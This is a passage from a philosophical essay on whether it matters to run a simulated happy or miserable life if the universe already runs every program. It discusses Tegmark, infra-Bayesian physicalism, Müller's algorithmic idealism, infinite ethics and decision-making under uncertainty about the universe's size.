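Requiring that a computation be physically run can work as a reply to a Platonist who agrees that some things are physical and others are only mathematical. But the requirement leads to a regress if our physical universe is just one mathematical structure among others.

1. Our universe is a mathematical structure.
2. Every other mathematical structure is equally real.
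3. For every program, some structure contains a computer that runs it.
4. So every program is running on a computer as real as any in our universe.

A defender might answer that a computer counts only if its own universe is physical. If being physical means that something runs the universe, a computer in a second universe has to run the first, a computer in a third has to run the second, and so on. The chain might never end, or it might go in a circle, as Tegmark imagines when he supposes that the memory stick does matter. Some of the universes the stick describes would contain an identical stick, which would "recursively" support its own existence. He sees no puzzle about which came first, because he thinks creation makes sense only within a spacetime. Or the chain might stop at a universe that is physical although nothing runs it, but then the defender must explain why our universe can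 have that status and the others can't.

There are endless chains and circles for every program, so neither excludes anything. In Kosoy and Appel's terms, if the physical state x describes what happens in every structure, then for each program x includes a working computer that displays its output. x would therefore differ if any output did. Whether or not the agent presses the button, the set α then contains only one computational universe, and the world runs both GOOD and BAD.

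The most direct way to stop the regress is to reject step 2 and hold that some structures are physically real and others are not. This doesn't answer Wheeler's question of why these equations, and not others, describe a real universe. But every theory leaves something unexplained, and Tegmark's doesn't explain why sufficiently intricate relations should feel like anything. An agent that accepts step 2 can instead single out the universe it lives in, as Lewis does, or give universes unequal weights, but either option needs a criterion beyond the requirement that a computation be run.

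A sceptical reader of infra-Bayesian physicalism raised a closely related doubt in a discussion with Kosoy. He wondered whether what he cares about is more like which computations physics runs or what various computations return, and whether the two even differ.

Suppose physics is computable, and let W again be the program for the world that contains the button. If the agent presses, W's history includes a computer that runs GOOD, so "physics runs GOOD" is a fact about what W does. An agent that cares only about W's history can therefore have the same preferences as one that cares only about what physics runs. Their preferences differ if the first agent also cares about other programs, such as the ones with "press" or "leave" written in. The reader's two options then differ only on whether one program has the special status of being the physical world. The answer to that question also determines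 whether the regress stops.

The reader granted that Kosoy's theory gives consistent answers to such questions, but it hadn't helped him clarify his own intuitions. He also wasn't convinced that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state. Kosoy replied that she judges a philosophical claim by whether it supports an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other theories we trust. Her standard gives some support to treating running as a distinct notion, because a physicalist agent needs that notion to find itself in the world. It gives less support to caring whether a program is run, since the theory also allows a loss function that depends only on outputs.

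### Can two agents disagree about what is running?

Whether a computation is running could hardly matter to the person in BAD if the answer depended on who was asking. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the answer does seem to depend on who is asking, because the theory counts any fact that a hypothesis asserts as manifest.

Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that the knower is also part of the physical world, so agents who know about each other should agree on what is running. They add that this matters for designing an AI that shares its user's loss function, since the AI and the user must agree on what is running to minimize the same loss.

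Kosoy and Appel's answer covers only agents who are part of the world. Tegmark writes that an infinitely intelligent mathematician could in principle derive all the properties of all universes, including what their inhabitants perceive. This mathematician would know every program's output, and so would have to conclude that every universe runs every program. If the mathematician is outside all these universes, no memory in them contains this knowledge, so Kosoy and Appel's answer doesn't apply. For this mathematician, their theory therefore doesn't distinguish programs that run from programs that merely exist.

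People don't reason this way about calculators. We know that 7 × 9 is 63, but we still say that a calculator in a drawer isn't working it out. We seem to set aside what we know and ask whether the calculator would be any different if the answer were 42. A physicalist could define running using this pretended ignorance. But that definition would need a rule for which mathematical facts to set aside, whereas Kosoy and Appel's theory starts from the agent's actual uncertainty.

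### What should one expect to experience?

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) replaces the question of what exists with the question of what one should expect to experience next. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him after his death. The patient asks whether he will really wake up in the simulation. His doctor replies that the only facts are that there is a human being now and there will be a computer later. Müller thinks there should be a better answer, because the patient is about to find out what happens to him even if nobody else can check it.

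His theory has two postulates. The first is that a "self state", an abstract pattern such as the arrangement of connections in a brain, determines everything about an agent at a given moment. The second is that each possible next state has an objective probability, equal to the one a universal method of induction would assign it from the current state alone. In a preliminary version, a self state is a finite string of bits, and the next state adds a 0 or a 1. The method gives higher probability to continuations that a computer can easily generate from the string so far. For most values of n, the probability of a 0 after n ones in a row is on the order of 1/n. Regularities in an agent's past therefore tend to continue.

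Agents in Müller's theory are not fundamentally located in any world. If a brain on a planet and a brain formed by chance in empty space have the same self state, it is a mistake to ask which of them you are. You should expect, by induction, that life on the planet will go on as usual, however many chance brains there are. Müller also denies that physical existence is a property a self state can have or lack.

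Müller applies this to Charlie, who lives in a simulated world that runs without outside interference. If someone shuts down the simulation, the pattern in the computer disappears. But Charlie's self state hasn't changed, so the probabilities of her next experiences are essentially the same, and she will probably go on living in her world. He calls the simulation more of a "movie" than a "zoo". If someone instead puts a giant pink rabbit next to her house, the figure on the screen will be astonished, but Charlie will probably continue in a world without the rabbit. Similarly, starting a simulation lets us share a world with someone whose experiences would have followed the same law anyway, rather than creating that person.

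If Müller is right, pressing the button does almost nothing for the people in GOOD and BAD, as long as both simulations run without interference. It determines which of these people have a counterpart in our world. Müller questions the argument that humanity should colonize the galaxy to make more conscious lives possible, because the argument assumes that only one possible world is real. The theory is more reassuring about the people around you. If a friend's self state contains enough information about the world you share, your predictions about what will happen to your friend match your friend's own prospects, even when you interact. But it is unclear whether you can improve those prospects, because the law refers only to your friend's self state.

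The theory still depends partly on an assumption about existence. Müller says that all self states exist mathematically, and that their transitions occur whether or not anything in our world realizes them. Someone who thinks that experience requires a run will deny that an unrealized state has a next experience, but the second postulate assumes that it does. Successful predictions could support the postulate, but the theory is meant to agree with ordinary physics in ordinary situations, and an outsider can't check whether Charlie's life continued after the computer stopped. Müller hopes that a better version will predict some of the peculiar statistics of quantum experiments, which would be a real test. The present version also implies that agents never forget anything, because each string contains all the earlier ones. He is working on a replacement.

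## What if the physical universe is large enough to run everything?

An agent that values only computations run by physical processes can ignore programs that exist merely as mathematics, but it must still count computations run in other galaxies. If space is infinite and its contents vary enough, computers somewhere run both GOOD and BAD whatever the agent does with its button. The argument against optimizing then doesn't depend on Platonism or Tegmark's hypothesis, because a large enough physical universe is sufficient.

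### How an infinite universe runs every program

We can divide space into regions, each big enough for a computer and the energy it needs to simulate one life. If each region independently has the same small probability p of ever running GOOD, the chance that none of n regions runs it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and there are 10¹⁰² regions, that chance is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If there are infinitely many regions, it is zero, and GOOD runs infinitely often.

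The same reasoning applies to any program that a region has some chance of running and that finishes in finite time, including every human life. Schmidhuber's hypothesis needed one computer with unlimited memory, but here each program can run on its own modest computer.

An infinite universe doesn't have to run every computation. The decimal 0.101010… goes on forever and never contains two 1s in a row. Space could be empty beyond some distance, or repeat a single pattern. The argument assumes that p stays above some fixed level however far out we go, and that distant regions develop more or less independently. The same laws seem to hold everywhere we look, which is some support for the first assumption, but we can't observe regions whose light has not reached us.

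The universe would also have to be far larger than the part we can see. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different records only 300 bits long, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The record of a life is much longer than 300 bits, so almost none of the possible lives run in the observable universe.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism also implies that such a universe runs everything, because a working computer for every program leaves only the correct computational universe in α. The conservative bridge transform gives the same result, because the hypothesis now contains a reason each program must run. In Kosoy and Appel's published version, R is a finite set of programs, so even a finite universe runs everything in R if it has a working computer for each program.

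### Quantum branches

Even a finite universe might run almost every computation if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. Quantum mechanics gives each possible result of a measurement a number called an amplitude, and the Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities. On the many-worlds interpretation, every result with a non-zero amplitude happens, each in its own branch of reality. Suppose a photon hits a half-silvered mirror, and a detector starts the program GOOD if the photon passes through and BAD if it bounces off. Both programs run, in different branches. Less likely quantum events could assemble almost any computer in some branch.

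Kosoy thinks that under her theory many-worlds "turns out to be false", as she wrote in the forum discussion where a sceptical reader questioned the theory. On her account, the outcomes of measurements exist, but the wavefunction, which assigns the amplitudes, does not. The universe draws the outcomes of all possible measurements from one joint distribution, under which each measurement taken separately obeys the Born rule and the universe does as little computation as possible.

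The Born rule gives each result at the mirror a probability of 1/2 but doesn't determine whether the other result also happens somewhere. The second condition seems to rule that out, since running both GOOD and BAD takes more computing than running just one of them. Kosoy concludes that, outside some strange thought experiments, agents don't split into copies and quantum randomness is ordinary randomness.

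She also said that she had not yet written the proofs out cleanly. The original transform never rules out that a program is running, so it can't rule out that every branch runs. Concluding that the other branches don't run requires adding either the principle that the universe computes as little as possible or something like the conservative transform.

Even if Kosoy is right about branches, space may still be infinite. She says that on her interpretation, Boltzmann brains, which occasionally form by chance, have no experiences. That would rule out some accidental runs of a computation, but not the runs on computers that people build in distant galaxies.

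### If exact copies count once

How much this matters depends on whether running a program a second time adds anything. In the same discussion, Kosoy said that for an infra-Bayesian physicalist two exact copies "definitely count as the same and not twice as much". This is because α records whether the world runs a program but not how often.

She allowed for an indirect exception, in which both copies are part of a single, more complex computation. For example, a program might simulate the life in GOOD twice and compare the results, and an agent could value that larger program separately. But a universe that runs everything also runs the larger program.

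Suppose the first run of GOOD is worth 10 and any further run is worth nothing. If n other regions each have a chance p of running GOOD, starting it here adds

10 · (1 − p)ⁿ

to the expected value. When np is 1, this is about 3.7, and when np is 10 it is about 0.0005. The agent's reason to press the button therefore fades as the universe grows, and in an infinite universe it is gone. Preventing BAD becomes pointless in the same way, because BAD continues elsewhere. The agent can't get round this by changing a detail of the happy life to make a new one, since another region runs the altered version.

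The agent still determines what its own program returns, so it can prefer "press" to "leave" if its loss depends on outputs. It can't have that preference if it cares only about which lives run, because every life that would follow from pressing also runs in a region where something other than the agent started it.

This is hard to accept in a concrete case. If someone could free a prisoner from torture, and an astronomer proved that an exact duplicate was suffering the same torture in an unreachable galaxy, most people would still see a point in freeing the prisoner. Kosoy's doubt about whether the number of copies is well defined seems a weak reason to treat two prisoners in different galaxies as one.

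### If every copy counts

Now suppose every run of GOOD adds 10 and every run of BAD subtracts 10, however many runs there are. The agent at the button changes the value of what happens in front of it by 20. But if both programs run infinitely often, the happy lives add up to infinity and the miserable ones to minus infinity, so their total is undefined. Even if all the lives were happy, the total would be infinite both before and after the agent acted.

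Nick Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). If we can do only a finite amount of good or harm, we seem unable to change the value of an infinite world. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) raises the same problem for risk-neutral total utilitarianism, which ranks acts by the expected sum of value. In an infinite universe, the theory seems to imply that none of our options is better than any other.

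Bostrom considers several repairs and finds that each has serious side effects. One is to discount lives by their distance in space or time, which can make the sum finite but makes the worth of a life depend on how far it is from some chosen point. Another is to use the average value per unit of volume, which stays finite, but pressing one button doesn't change an average over infinite space. A third is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that get larger when we add 10 to them. However, the total can then depend on arbitrary choices about how to add up the lives.

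Comparing the two outcomes region by region is more promising. The comparison starts with a small sphere around the button and expands it. Once the sphere includes the computer, the outcome in which the agent presses is ahead by 20, and it stays 20 ahead however large the sphere becomes. So pressing is better, even though neither outcome has a total. Alternatively, an agent could count only the changes it causes, which also come to 20. Bostrom worries that with this approach, even a tiny chance of causing an infinite change would outweigh any finite good, a problem he calls fanaticism.

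Tarsney and Wilkinson are more hopeful. They argue that many ways of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the part we can affect existed, if that part is finite. They accept that substantial problems remain if our acts could have infinite predictable effects, which they consider improbable but not impossible.

These repairs help less than they seem to if an agent counts copies and doesn't care about places. Whether or not the agent presses, GOOD and BAD each run infinitely often. We could pair every run in one outcome with a run of the same program in the other and have none left over, so the same computations run equally many times in both. The growing sphere finds a difference only because it pairs runs by location, matching a run of GOOD in this room with a run of BAD in this room. It therefore relies on the same attachment to places that a computationalist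 needed in order to borrow Lewis's reply to the charge that modal realism makes ethics pointless.

An agent that counts copies only once can't use Tarsney and Wilkinson's advice. It has to consider which computations run in the part of the universe it can't affect, because they determine whether a computation it could run would be new.

Averaging value over space works better when combined with updateless decision theory. In a universe that runs everything, infinitely many copies of the agent face the same button, and they all return the same word because they are running the same program. If there is on average one copy in every volume V, and the buttons work, returning "press" instead of "leave" raises the average value by 20/V. The increase is tiny, but the agent only needs to know that it is positive. The agent still needs a theory of space, though, to measure volume.

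### Acting on the chance that the universe is small

Nobody knows that the universe runs everything. Suppose an agent puts a probability of 0.99 on this, and thinks that in such a universe acts A and B would each have a value of 100. It puts the remaining 0.01 on a smaller universe, where A is worth 10 and B is worth nothing. The expected values are

EU(A) = 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 = 99.1

EU(B) = 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99.0.

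So A is better by 0.1. In general, the difference is (1 − q) × 10, where q is the probability that everything runs. As with uncertainty about plenitude, a higher q shrinks the difference, but A is still better for every q below 1.

Ross (2006) gives a similar argument about moral theories in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*. In one example, an agent must choose whether to send a trolley left or right. The agent gives some credence to a theory on which left is better and some to nihilism, on which neither direction is better. Nihilism supplies no reason to go right, so the reason to go left is unopposed. Ross concludes that when deciding how to act, we must reject any theory on which no act is better than another, however probable that theory is.

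The argument seems stronger here than in Ross's setting, where two moral theories may have no common scale, so it can be unclear how to compare their stakes. Here, the agent choosing between A and B has one utility function and is uncertain only about the size of the universe.

An agent can choose A without believing that the universe is small, but its bets will then differ oddly from its beliefs. Suppose an agent that counts copies once must choose between two tickets. The first creates one happy life if the universe is small, and the second creates a thousand if the universe runs everything. The agent should take the first ticket even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the universe runs everything, because the second ticket would only duplicate lives that already exist.

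### When uncertainty is not enough

At q = 1 the difference between A and B is zero, so the agent again has no reason to choose one over the other. But setting q = 1 requires certainty about regions of space that nobody can observe, which would be unreasonable. Certainty is a little more tempting for someone who thinks plenitude is a necessary truth, but people can be wrong about necessary truths too.

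A more realistic difficulty is that acts may still matter slightly in a universe that runs everything. For example, the agent might give a little weight to how often a program runs, and B might do better by that standard. The table shows how the expected values change if we alter only the hypothesis with probability 0.99.

| In the universe that runs everything | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Better act |
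|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both worth 100 | 99.1 | 99.0 | A |
| A is worth 100 and B is worth 100.2 | 99.1 | 99.198 | B |
| A and B both have infinite positive value | Infinite | Infinite | Neither, by expected value |
| Neither act has a defined value | Undefined | Undefined | No comparison |

In the second row, an advantage of 0.2 in the large universe outweighs an advantage of 10 in the small one, because the large universe is 99 times as probable. So an agent can ignore the large universe when its acts make no difference there, but not when they make a small one. Ross draws the same distinction. He calls a theory relatively deflationary if it makes acts differ only slightly, and he weighs its probability against its disparity, which is the value of the best option minus the average value of the others. With two acts, the disparities in the second row are 0.2 and 10. Multiplied by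 the probabilities, they come to 0.198 for the large universe and 0.1 for the small one.

In the last two rows, the infinite universe makes the expected value calculation unusable even if its probability is one in a billion, because any positive fraction of an infinite or undefined value is still infinite or undefined. MacAskill argues in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that a possibility of nihilism, or of incomparability more generally, has the same effect on expected value.

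One could give up on expected values and simply choose A over B if some hypothesis favours A and none favours B. But MacAskill argues that the principle Ross relies on leads to preference cycles. For example, suppose there are three acts and three theories, and each theory ranks only one pair. The first ranks A above B, the second B above C, and the third C above A. An agent following the rule would then choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

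A stricter rule avoids this cycle by requiring the remaining hypotheses to rank A and B as exactly equal. An agent that counts all copies of a program as one can use this rule. In a universe that runs everything, the same programs run after either act, so the acts tie even if nobody can put a finite value on them. An agent that counts every copy and has no way of comparing infinite outcomes can't use the rule, because it can't rank A and B in the infinite universe, even as equal.

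Both rules also fail as soon as one hypothesis favours B. The agent at the button can hardly rule out every world in which the button is wired backwards, so that pressing it starts BAD. The agent has to weigh those worlds against the ordinary ones, which requires finite values.

Kosoy thinks a physicalist's loss function should be bounded, for the same reasons as anyone else's. A bound would keep expected losses finite. But if each additional life counts for less as the total approaches the bound, an agent in a universe that already contains very many lives can hardly change its loss.

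### Too many copies of the agent

Infra-Bayesian physicalism contains a version of the argument from uncertainty that needs no extra rule. A hypothesis may imply that the world contains no copies of the agent, one copy, or a great many. Kosoy and Appel note that a hypothesis that implies so many copies that it no longer predicts anything typically has little influence on the agent's choice, because "whatever you do, everything happens anyway".

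Suppose a selfish agent must go through either the left or the right door. Its loss is 0 if it finds a green room and 10 if it finds a red one. On the ordinary hypothesis, there is one copy of the agent, and the green room is on the left. On the crowded hypothesis, there are so many copies, in such varied buildings, that some find a green room and others a red one whichever door they choose. The copies all choose the same door because they run the same program on the same input.

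In the original version of the theory, the loss of a selfish agent is the loss of its best-off copy. On the crowded hypothesis this is 0 for either door. If that hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, the expected loss is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0 for the left door,

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the right.

So the agent goes left, entirely because of the ordinary hypothesis. The crowded hypothesis keeps its probability of 0.9, since finding a green room or a red one is no evidence against it, but it doesn't affect the decision. A hypothesis on which the agent doesn't exist has no effect either, for a similar reason, so the hypotheses that matter most are those on which the agent probably exists and its actions affect what happens to it.

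In a footnote, Kosoy and Appel mention an exception for a loss function that depends only on the agent's actions, not on its observations. Suppose the agent loses 10 by going through the right door, whatever is behind it. If its program returns "right", every copy goes right, and even the best-off copy loses 10. If it returns "left", no copy loses anything. Under the crowded hypothesis, the left door is now better by 10, and the hypothesis has its full influence.

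Kosoy and Appel say that such examples seem contrived. That is a fair criticism of a loss function that ignores observations completely, but many people care to some extent about their own actions, apart from the consequences. Someone who has promised to press the button may want to keep the promise even in a universe where GOOD and BAD both run regardless. All copies of that person who have made the same promise and have the same evidence will keep it or break it together.
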